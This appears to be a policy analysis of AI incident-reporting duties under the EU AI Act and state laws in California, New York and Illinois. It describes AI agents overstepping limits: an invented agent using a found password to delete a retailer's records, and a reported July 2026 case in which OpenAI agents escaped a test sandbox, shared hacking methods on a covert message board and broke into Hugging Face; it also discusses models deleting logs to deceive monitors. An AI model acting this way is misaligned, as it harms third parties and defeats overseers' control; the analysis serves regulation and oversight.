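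Two weeks is long compared with the time a run of this size can take. On 100,000 H100s at 40% use, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about three days and a run of 10^26 takes 29. A developer that made its estimate the evening before training began could meet the deadline by notifying the Commission after the smaller run had finished or halfway through the larger one. Most developers plan such runs months ahead, so their notices should arrive before training begins, but only their own records show when they knew. The EU deadline is still tighter than the quarterly schedule in the draft US rule.

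Officials learn little from the notice itself. The developer must give the estimated compute to two significant figures and describe how it worked out the estimate. Under the guidelines, it does not have to give a start date, the model's purpose or the security around the model's weights, although the US order covered security.

A developer can argue in its notice that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size. It should support this with benchmark results, actual or forecast, and the Commission strongly advises it to add details such as the architecture, parameter count and training methods. The Commission may therefore learn more about a model when the developer contests the classification than when it accepts it. The Commission does not accept safeguards as an argument, because a model with safeguards still poses the risk they are meant to control. The developer's duties continue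 while the Commission decides.

The Commission can also add a model to the class if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from its Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts described in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). This means the EU rules can cover a capable model trained with little compute, the kind that concerned Sara Hooker, if it comes to the Commission's attention. The US order had no such route for models below its threshold.

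### How to count the compute

The EU guidelines say developers should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, so they cannot stay below the threshold by treating pre-training and later reinforcement learning as two runs. The draft US rule, by contrast, left open whether developers had to add up separate stages of training.

The count also includes the compute used to generate non-public training data, even data the developer discards. If a model writes 100 answers and the developer trains on the best 10, the compute used to generate all 100 counts.

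Developers may leave out:

- testing and red-teaming
- exploratory research and failed experiments
- the generation of data that is publicly accessible
- the training of auxiliary models, such as reward models, which score another model's answers
- the training of a parent model used in distillation.

The exclusion for distillation matters most because a company could train a small model on the outputs of a model trained with 10^26 FLOP and count only the compute used to train the small model and generate its data. The guidelines may close part of this gap when one developer makes both models, because they treat later development from the same large pre-training run as work on a single model. That rule does not close the gap when a different company does the distilling.

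Developers can choose how to estimate the total. One method uses the formula from the first section, 6 × N × D. The other starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

where N is now the number of chips, L the duration in seconds, H each chip's peak speed and U the share of that speed actually achieved. The 29-day figure for a run of 10^26 FLOP comes from this calculation.

The Commission accepts any method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30% of the estimate. A developer could honestly estimate 8 × 10^24 FLOP, below the threshold, when the true total was 1.04 × 10^25, just above it. The 30% margin is still much smaller than the margin of error in Epoch AI's estimates from benchmark scores. Developers also have to document their assumptions, so the AI Office can ask to see how they reached the estimate.

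### What counts as a serious incident

Article 55(1)(c) applies to developers of models with systemic risk. They must keep track of serious incidents, document them, and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Reports must also cover possible corrective measures. The definition is in Article 3(49), which DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, quotes. An incident or malfunction is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of four outcomes:

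- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

DLA Piper notes that the Act leaves many of these terms undefined or vague, and that industry has criticised the confusion. For example, the relevant article of the Act puts no figure on serious harm to property. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, on an incident OpenAI had not formally reported, also says the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be.

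Another difficulty is that the definition covers AI systems, the finished products that companies build around models, while Article 55 covers the models themselves. The Commission's guidelines therefore apply the same four outcomes to incidents involving a model. They also add serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure, including cyberattacks, theft of the weights and a model copying its own weights out of the company.

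The Commission's addition matters because stolen weights may not harm anyone for months. If only the four outcomes counted, a developer could argue that it had nothing to report until the thief used the model. But the Commission bases the addition on a developer's other duties under Article 55, to control systemic risks and protect its models, rather than on the definition's wording. The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

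Article 73 sets separate reporting rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Their makers report to a national regulator in the country where the incident occurred. *EU AI Act serious incident reporting*, a practical guide for companies, gives deadlines of 15 days in general, 10 days for a death, and two days for widespread infringements and the most serious incidents. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on Article 73 expressly excludes reports on general-purpose models.

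The two sets of reporting rules also take effect at different times. The duty to report incidents involving frontier models has applied since August 2025. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026 as the start date for the Article 73 rules. The EU has since postponed the obligations for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to the Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

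### What the Code of Practice adds

Article 55 does not define "undue delay" or list what a report must contain. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission in 2025, fills in these details in its Safety and Security chapter. Signing the code is voluntary. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories and Meta as the most prominent developer not to sign.

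Signatories must send the AI Office a Model Report, which describes the model, its risks and what the developer has done about them. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal analysis from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, quotes two requirements that directly affect what regulators can see and that the US order did not include. The Model Report must describe how the developer has used the model and expects to use it, including to build, oversee or test other models. It must also outline how the developer intends to improve the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI.

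The Model Report's weakness is its timing. It is due by the time the developer places the model on the market, or up to 15 working days later if the developer sends an interim report first. By then the model may have been in internal use for months. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. Signatories must assess risks from the start of development and continue only if they themselves judge those risks acceptable. The AI Office encourages informal contact during training, which may give it earlier warning when a developer cooperates.

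Commitment 9 of the chapter covers incidents and sets short reporting deadlines, which run from the moment the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement. The law firm act legal sets out these deadlines in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

| Type of harm | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights | 5 days |
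| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

A developer must report an incident involving infrastructure or deaths once it reasonably suspects that its model was a cause. It cannot wait for proof, which could take months when the model was one of several causes. After the initial report, the developer must send an update every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. It can group similar incidents into one report if it meets the deadline for the earliest incident. It must keep its records for at least five years.

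A developer that has not signed the Code must still notify the Commission of large models and report serious incidents. The Code's deadlines and its list of what reports must contain do not bind the developer, but it must explain why its own way of complying is adequate, and the Commission assesses the explanation. A non-signatory that took three weeks to report stolen weights, for example, would have to justify exceeding the five days that signatories have. Christoph adds that non-signatories can expect more information requests and will have to provide more detail.

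### The reporting template and an invented case

The Commission published a reporting template for these incidents on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. The template's fields follow the nine items in Commitment 9. An invented case shows what a developer would enter in each field.

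Suppose a developer sells a coding model in the EU and also uses it internally. On 2 March, staff tell an agent running on the model to clear space on the company's storage. The agent finds a password in an old log file, uses it to enter the servers of a former customer, a Belgian furniture retailer, and deletes the retailer's order records. The retailer restores them from a backup within two days, at a cost of €300,000. The agent also changes a setting, which exposes the addresses of 4,000 shoppers online. The developer traces the intrusion to its agent on 3 March.

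Nobody died or fell ill, and a furniture shop is not critical infrastructure. Exposing the addresses probably breached data protection law, which protects a fundamental right. The repair cost might count as serious harm to property, though a lawyer could dispute whether €300,000 is serious for a large retailer or whether deleted records are property. On either ground, the report is due within 15 days, by 18 March.

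The intrusion is also a cyberattack carried out by the model. The deadline is 8 March if the breach is serious and the Commission's phrase "related to the model" covers attacks on other companies' computers. A developer could argue that it covers only attacks on the model or on the hardware that runs it. The wording is ambiguous, so a cautious developer would report by 8 March.

| Field | What the developer must give | Entry in the invented case |
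|---|---|---|
| 1. Dates | When the incident began and ended, or the best approximation | 2 to 4 March |
| 2. Harm | The damage and who suffered it | Retailer lost its order records for two days; 4,000 shoppers' addresses exposed |
| 3. Chain of events | What led to the incident, directly or indirectly | Storage task, password in a log, login, deletion |
| 4. Model | Which model was involved | Name and version of the coding model |
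| 5. Evidence | A description of the material that shows the model's involvement | Agent's command history; retailer's server logs |
| 6. Response | What the developer has done or plans to do | Stopped the agent, cancelled the password, told the retailer |
| 7. Recommendation | What the authorities should do, if anything | Warn other companies whose passwords were in the same logs |
| 8. Root cause | The model's outputs, the inputs behind them, and any safeguards that failed | Instruction set no limits; no check on logins to outside servers |
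| 9. Patterns | Related findings from monitoring after release, such as data on near-misses | Eleven earlier attempts to use passwords found in files, all blocked |

The first seven fields belong in the initial report, and the developer must mark anything it does not yet know as unknown. Fields 8 and 9 would help officials most in judging whether a similar incident could happen again, but the developer may leave them blank until the final report. If the developer resolved the incident on 30 April, that report would be due by 29 June, almost four months after the intrusion.

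In field 5 the developer describes its evidence but does not have to hand it over, so the AI Office would need to request the command history to check whether the account in field 3 was accurate. Act legal also points out that the form has no field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, even though reporting has three stages. The Commission's draft form for high-risk systems, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), has such a field.

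If a safeguard had blocked the agent's login to the retailer, the developer would have had no serious incident to report. The eleven earlier attempts were the best warning that one would succeed, but under this procedure the AI Office would learn of them only after that had happened.

### Models not yet on the market

If the agent had instead been running on a model several months before the model's release, it is unclear under the Act whether the developer would have had to report the intrusion, and lawyers disagree.

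The argument against a duty rests on the Act's definitions. Article 3(63)'s definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Article 3(3) defines a "provider", the company that bears these duties, as one that develops a model and places it on the market. Placing a model on the market means first making it available in the EU, under Article 3(9). Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, argues that these definitions together make incident reporting depend on a model being on the market. It calls this a structural gap in a law designed around finished models.

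Other parts of the Act are hard to reconcile with that reading. Article 52 requires a developer to give notice once it knows that its model will cross the threshold, normally long before release. The preamble describes the incident duty as arising when "the development or use of the model" causes a serious incident (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 115*). The word "development" would add little if the duty began only at release. The Commission's guidelines treat a model as the same model from the start of its large pre-training run, and require developers to assess and reduce its systemic risks from then on.

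The case for early notice is stronger than the case for early incident reports because the words "will be met" are in an article of the Act. The argument for early incident reports relies on non-binding guidelines and a recital, which helps courts interpret an article but cannot override it. Even the notice duty may depend on a developer's plans. One answer in the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes developers notifying the Commission "when developing" a model with systemic risk, but another refers to models "to be placed on the EU market". A developer that intended to keep a model for itself could argue that it did not have to notify the Commission.

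The developer's position is weakest when the unreleased model is a new version of one already on the market. If both come from the same large pre-training run, the guidelines treat them as one model, so the new version counts as already on the market. The developer has much more room to argue when the model comes from a new pre-training run.

Internal use can also bring an unreleased model within the Act. The Commission counts a model as placed on the market if the developer uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. A model that runs part of a commercial service could qualify, while one that helps with occasional research probably would not. Pistillo proposes a wider reading, in which the Act covers internal use in general unless the developer built and uses the model solely for scientific research and development.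 On his reading, research and testing before internal use arguably stay outside the Act. The developer in the example would have to report the intrusion because the agent was doing ordinary company work, but might not have to if the agent had been taking a test.

This distinction became important in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported questions about whether the Act covers such escapes. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Until the Court of Justice rules on the point, developers will decide first which reading to follow. If a developer chooses the narrow one, the AI Office may learn of a failure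 during testing only from a victim, a whistleblower or the answer to an information request.

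## Reporting duties in California, New York and Illinois

The revocation of the federal order in January 2025 left the United States with no standing federal requirement for developers to report on frontier models. California filled part of the gap with Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which its governor signed on 29 September 2025 and which took effect at the start of 2026. New York and Illinois have since passed laws that repeat most of SB 53's definitions almost word for word, and both take effect on 1 January 2027. Dunne (2026) writes in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* that the three laws appear to be "an intentionally coordinated set".

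Under these laws, the states receive reports of certain incidents and periodic summaries of the risks from internal use. None of the laws itself requires a developer to tell the state that it is planning a training run or how much compute a model took. The compute threshold only determines which companies must comply.

### Who has to comply with SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, so a developer cannot stay below the threshold by treating these stages as separate runs, as it might have done under the draft federal rule. Unlike the EU guidelines, the statute does not specify whether the compute used to generate training data counts.

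A "frontier developer" is a company that has trained, or started training, such a model using that much compute itself. A business that fine-tunes another company's model using little compute of its own is not covered. A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers.

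Revenue is a poor measure of a new company's resources. A startup could raise several billion dollars, train a model above the threshold and use it only in-house. Without sales, it would not have to write a safety framework or report to the state on internal use, and it would not have to publish anything about the model unless it released it. It would still have to report critical safety incidents, but it would not face SB 53's civil penalties for failing to do so, because those apply only to large frontier developers.

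Outsiders also cannot always tell which models the law covers, as Epoch AI's wide range for Claude Opus 4 showed. A developer has to work out the true figure to know its duties, but does not have to give it to anyone. The law requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after, whether to update the definitions, taking into account whether outsiders could verify that the law applies to a company.

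### What developers must publish

A large frontier developer must publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework", a document describing how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the capability thresholds the developer uses, the security of unreleased weights, the use of outside assessors, the response to critical safety incidents, and the risks of internal use, such as a model getting around oversight. The developer chooses its own thresholds and safeguards. It must review the framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification.

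A second document, the transparency report, is due when a developer releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. For smaller frontier developers, it contains only basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large frontier developers must also summarize the catastrophic-risk assessments they carried out under their framework, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. A system card, the technical document that developers commonly publish with a new model, is enough if it contains this information.

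Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must explain the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time.

Officials and the public get all this information at the same time, and developers report on a particular model only when they release it. The state can learn about unreleased models through two confidential channels, both run by the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES).

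### Four kinds of critical safety incident

The first channel is for critical safety incidents. Their definition depends on another term, "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things:

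- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user.

A critical safety incident is any of the following:

1. unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, if it leads to "death or bodily injury"
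2. harm resulting from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk"
3. "death or bodily injury" caused by loss of control of a frontier model
4. a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

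The injury requirement makes the clause on weights far less useful. If a foreign intelligence service copies a model's weights, the developer has nothing to report under that clause until somebody is hurt, and by then it may be unable to trace the injury to the theft. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice must report such a theft within five days. In SB 53's chapter on whistleblower protections, a theft of weights that leads to "damage to, or loss of, property" also counts as a critical safety incident. The legislature did not explain why the reporting duty uses a narrower definition.

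The catastrophe clause, read most naturally, applies only if more than 50 people are killed or seriously injured, or if damage exceeds $1 billion. A fall in a company's share value does not count. The wording leaves open a broader reading that would also cover, for example, $200 million of damage from a cyberattack that could easily have done far more. A full-scale disaster would be in the news within hours, so the useful part of a report would be the disclosure that a model had helped to cause it.

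The Act does not define "loss of control", but the injury requirement narrows the clause substantially. The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 apparently injured nobody, so this clause did not cover it. Press summaries have overstated the duty. Fortune (2026), for example, said reports are generally due when unauthorised access or loss of control leads to "injuries or damages", but property damage alone counts only under the catastrophe clause.

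The deception clause is the only one that does not require any harm, so it is the closest SB 53 comes to requiring reports of near-misses. It applies only when a model deceives its own developer, not a customer or an outside evaluator. It also excludes deception during tests designed to elicit it, which is sensible because developers run many such tests and reports on all of them would overwhelm Cal OES. The exclusion should not apply if a model hides its actions during an ordinary test of its hacking skills, although a developer might argue that it does. The developer also judges whether the deception demonstrates "materially increased" catastrophic risk, and the statute sets no baseline for the comparison.

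This definition is much narrower than the EU's. In the previous section's invented case, an agent broke into a Belgian furniture retailer's servers, and the developer probably had to report it under the EU rules. SB 53 would not have required a report, because nobody was injured, the damage was far below $1 billion and the agent did not deceive its developer. If the agent had also altered its own logs to hide the login from the company's monitoring, the deception clause might have applied, but only if the developer accepted that the behaviour showed an increased risk of catastrophe.

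California's SB 53 is clearer than the EU's law about models that are not yet on the market. Its duty covers any frontier model a developer has, released or not, so it applies whether or not internal use counts as placing a model on the market. There may still be a gap during training, because SB 53 defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. A model that has used 6 × 10^25 so far has not reached that total, even if its developer plans to go well past it.

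### When a report is due and what it contains

A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to Cal OES. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must disclose it within 24 hours to an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, but not necessarily Cal OES.

The reporting form must cover four items:

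- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- a "short and plain statement" describing it
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model.

California's statute does not expressly require a report to include the model's name, the cause, the evidence, the safeguards that failed or the developer's response, all of which a report under the EU Code must include. The statute's list of required contents is a minimum, so Cal OES could add fields to its form. A developer that learns more later may file an amended report but is not required to, whereas the EU Code requires updates every four weeks and a final report. Cal OES could therefore receive a one-paragraph report of a serious deception and no further information unless the developer chose to send it.

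Incident reports are exempt from the California Public Records Act, which lets people request state documents. The legislature justified the exemption by saying that publication could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Cal OES and the state's Attorney General may, but are not required to, pass the reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security.

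### Summaries of the risks from internal use

Of SB 53's provisions, the second confidential channel comes closest to giving the state information about a model before its release. A large frontier developer must send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. Summaries are due every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer sets and communicates to Cal OES in writing.

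Suppose a developer sends a summary on 31 March, starts using a new model internally on 5 April and releases it on 15 June. The next summary is due at the end of June. By then the model has been in internal use for almost three months and on sale for two weeks, so the public gets the transparency report before the state gets the confidential summary. On a six-month schedule, the summary would not be due until the end of September. The Act does not define a "reasonable" schedule, and Cal OES has no power to approve or reject one.

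The duty also applies only if the developer has carried out an assessment. The framework must describe how the developer assesses the risks of internal use, but the developer decides which models to assess and when. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies its assessment process to released models and, only "in some cases", to models in internal use, for the risk that they might circumvent oversight. A model that OpenAI uses internally but does not assess would not have to appear in any summary.

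The Act also does not specify what a summary must contain, so a developer could comply without listing the models it uses internally or what it uses them for. The EU's Model Report must describe internal use, but it is due around the time of release. California may therefore receive information about a model earlier than the EU does, but in less detail.

Cal OES must restrict the summaries to staff with a specific need to know. They are exempt from public-records requests, and the provision that lets officials forward incident reports to other parts of government does not mention the summaries. A summary describing a dangerous model might therefore reach only a few people in an emergency-management agency.

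### Cal OES and the idea of "trust but verify"

Cal OES receives both kinds of document through one secure website. Its page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, belongs to the California Cybersecurity Integration Center and also invites members of the public to submit reports, so a victim of an incident can alert the state when the developer has not. Under the statute, Cal OES must review incident reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public.

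From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must report annually to the legislature and the governor, giving anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. Aggregation does little to hide a company's identity when there are only a few developers, and with one or two incidents in a year, Cal OES would have to choose between a very vague account and one that identifies the company. The report does not have to cover internal use, so legislators may not even learn how many summaries the state received.

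The reasoning behind this design appears in Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace with Scott Singer as lead writer. It starts from an evidence dilemma. If lawmakers regulate a fast-moving technology too early, they may fix poor rules in place, and if they wait for certainty they may leave the public exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce the missing evidence. It trusts developers, who have most of the expertise, to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies check their claims. (Several people behind the report have since changed jobs. One of its writers now works at Cal OES and another at Anthropic, and one of its advisers is at OpenAI.)

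There is a reasonable case for trusting developers with the design, because a detailed rule written in 2025 might have been out of date a year later. SB 53 is much weaker on the "verify" half. It gives Cal OES no power to inspect a developer, interview its staff or obtain the assessment behind a summary. It relies on the ban on misleading statements, employees who come forward and lawsuits by the Attorney General. Ziosi and colleagues accept that the law is only a first step. They want California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

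They also list triage, or deciding which incident reports need urgent attention, which need follow-up and which can wait, among the early design choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. The statute does a little of this by requiring developers to report imminent dangers to a suitable authority within 24 hours. Cal OES has to sort all other reports using a date, a short description and the developer's own reasons for reporting. From these details alone, it would be hard to tell a single strange episode from a fault affecting many copies of a model. The statute lets Cal OES add fields for the model's version, the safeguard that failed and whether the behaviour was continuing, which would make triage much easier.

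### How New York and Illinois differ

New York's governor signed the final text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate) on 27 March 2026. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) had noted in February that the act matched California's law instead of adding to a patchwork of state rules. Illinois's governor signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly), on 6 July. It was the first state law to require frontier developers to undergo an independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The New York and Illinois laws both use California's compute threshold, revenue test and four kinds of critical safety incident.

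| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Start of 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with some duties from 1 January 2028 |
| Trigger for an incident report | Four kinds of critical safety incident | Same four kinds | Same four kinds |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or from facts supporting a reasonable belief | 72 hours from facts supporting a reasonable belief |
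| Deadline if life is in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Recipient | Cal OES | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management and homeland security agency, and the Attorney General |
| Contents of the form | Date, reasons, short statement, link to internal use | Same | Same |
| Internal-use summaries | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule set by the developer | Every three months, or on a schedule the office agrees to | Every three months, or on a schedule the agency agrees to |
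| Outside audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| First annual state report | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 | By 1 January 2029 |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The change in when the reporting period starts matters more than its reduction from 15 days to 72 hours. Suppose that on 1 June, monitoring software flags an internal agent for deleting its own logs. By 3 June, staff have enough evidence for a reasonable belief that the model deceived them in a way the law covers. On 24 June, after an investigation, a committee formally concludes that it was a critical safety incident. In Illinois, the report is due on 6 June. In California, the developer could argue that it "discovered" the incident only on 24 June, making the report due on 9 July.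 New York's law gives both starting points without specifying that the earlier one applies, so a developer there might argue for 27 June.

New York and Illinois also make it easier to find out which companies their laws cover. Before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in either state, a large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement there that names its owners and people officials can contact. Each state will publish a list of the companies that have filed. The statement does not have to cover individual models or training runs, but officials would at least have a reason to ask about a company missing from the list. New York's office may also write rules requiring more information, including about what happens after an incident. Cal OES has no comparable power, so California's legislature would probably have to amend SB 53 to get the same result.

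New York's office can also share more of what it receives. It may send internal-use summaries as well as incident reports to other government bodies, and must consider sending them to the state's Attorney General. In Illinois, the Attorney General receives incident reports directly.

The Illinois audit goes furthest towards checking developers' claims. Each year a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents, although the developer can insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no notes. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material departures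 and assess the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

State officials can ask to see the audit report, but the developer's permitted redactions still apply, so an auditor paid by the developer may see more than the government does. The audit also covers only the section of the Act on frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries, and the duty to report incidents is in a different section. An auditor should still examine how a developer identifies incidents, because the framework has to describe this and the developer has to follow it. But checking that the developer reported every incident is not formally part of the audit.

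The Illinois audit requirement does not begin until 1 January 2028, a year after the rest of the law takes effect, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The duty to have a framework starts on the same date. The first audit reports may therefore not appear until well into 2028.

All three states allow a federal standard to replace some of their own requirements if it is at least substantially equivalent. California and New York limit this to incident reporting. Illinois allows it for the whole Act, but only if the federal standard also requires independent audits, a difference that the law firm Wilson Sonsini highlights. A developer using a federal standard in New York must send the state copies of its federal incident reports at the same time. California's SB 53 has no such condition, so if Cal OES accepted a federal standard that did not involve reporting to California, it could stop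 receiving incident reports from developers that chose to follow that standard.

### The Midas Project's complaint

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. The accusation concerned documents that OpenAI had to publish, so it was a test of whether outsiders can detect a breach.

OpenAI had published its Frontier Governance Framework in May and identified it as the framework that SB 53 requires. It covers four kinds of risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI describes three tiers of increasing risk for each of these except harmful manipulation, where it calls its approach "exploratory". Nolan and Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that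 the company had since released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without assigning any of them a tier in any category. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, argued that SB 53 lets developers choose their own rules but requires them to follow them.

OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It said its older Preparedness Framework was still the basis for its approach to serious risks, and the newer document explained how its practices fitted particular legal requirements. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra under the older framework and placed Astra in the highest category for cyber risk. The Midas Project answered that the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control.

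The complaint about the missing tier labels is weaker than the one about the missing loss-of-control assessment. SB 53 requires summaries of assessments and their results but doesn't specify their format, and OpenAI promises in its framework to use tiers only "where appropriate and practicable". For cyber risk, the published assessment of Astra contains much of the information a tier would have given. The missing loss-of-control assessment is harder to explain. OpenAI describes most of its tiers for that risk as "exploratory", but it also states in the framework that it currently estimates the severity and probability of loss-of-control harms. SB 53 appears to require OpenAI to publish a summary of that estimate if it made one for Astra, and OpenAI appears to have departed from its own framework if it didn't.

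Outsiders could learn that much by comparing two sets of public documents, which is a benefit of the duty to publish. But they could not find out whether OpenAI had never done the assessment or had done it and withheld the results, a difference that matters greatly for public safety. Cal OES might know more if one of OpenAI's confidential summaries covered the model, but the public could not tell.

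An earlier dispute was about what a developer's own rules meant. In February, The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's Preparedness Framework required for a model with high cyber risk. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said the watchdog had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that this model did not. Anyone could read the framework, but OpenAI had most of the evidence about the model's autonomy. Loose wording therefore makes a breach harder to prove than precise commitments would.

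Only the California Attorney General can sue for civil penalties under SB 53. The Attorney General can also issue subpoenas, a power SB 53 does not give Cal OES. Developers may still resist those subpoenas. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over its models' cyberattacks, the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleged that the company had answered subpoenas mainly with public material and redacted, high-level descriptions of selected incidents.

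## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents running on two OpenAI models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody had instructed the agents to do this. OpenAI staff had seen parts of the same behaviour in May and June, but law enforcement first heard of the break-in from Hugging Face, which did not know who had attacked it. California's SB 53 had been in force for six months, but state officials concluded that it did not require OpenAI to report the incident.

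### How the agents got out

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI explained in its technical report of 26 August that it ran the test without the filters that normally block hacking, to measure the models' full ability. It relied instead on a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct route to the internet. The agents could still fetch software packages through an internal server. They exploited previously unknown flaws in that server to reach the internet, then searched Hugging Face for the test's answers.

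Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. It was about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, the commercial model that also took part.

The behaviour began in training two months earlier. On 8 May OpenAI accidentally gave an agent a task that was impossible because it depended on online files the agent could not open. The agent tried to reach the internet through the package server and failed, but it left a file there. Four days later another agent wrote a note on the server asking for a file it needed. More agents found these notes and added their own, and the server became a message board where they later shared passwords and hacking methods.

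By 26 May agents had used the server to get onto the internet. At about that time an internal team noticed both the messages and the forbidden internet access. Also on 26 May, in separate research, agents found six Hugging Face access tokens that users had exposed online and used them to create a repository on Hugging Face. This was more than six weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July, though OpenAI has found no link between the two episodes.

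On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the message board and moving through the network, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the package server, which went offline. Responders then discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. They rebuilt the server, blocked the known flaws and told the vendor, JFrog. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents regained internet access just after midnight on 8 July (UTC).

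OpenAI wrote that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board, or understand its significance, when they dealt with the outage. One of the company's teams had seen it in May. A reporting duty that starts when a developer "discovers" an incident is hard to apply here because different people in the company held different pieces of the evidence.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew at the time |
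|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the package server | An internal team at OpenAI |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags agents' activity on the network | OpenAI's on-call responders, who let the test continue |
| 5 July | Responders find that agents have taken over the server | OpenAI's responders, and JFrog from 6 July |
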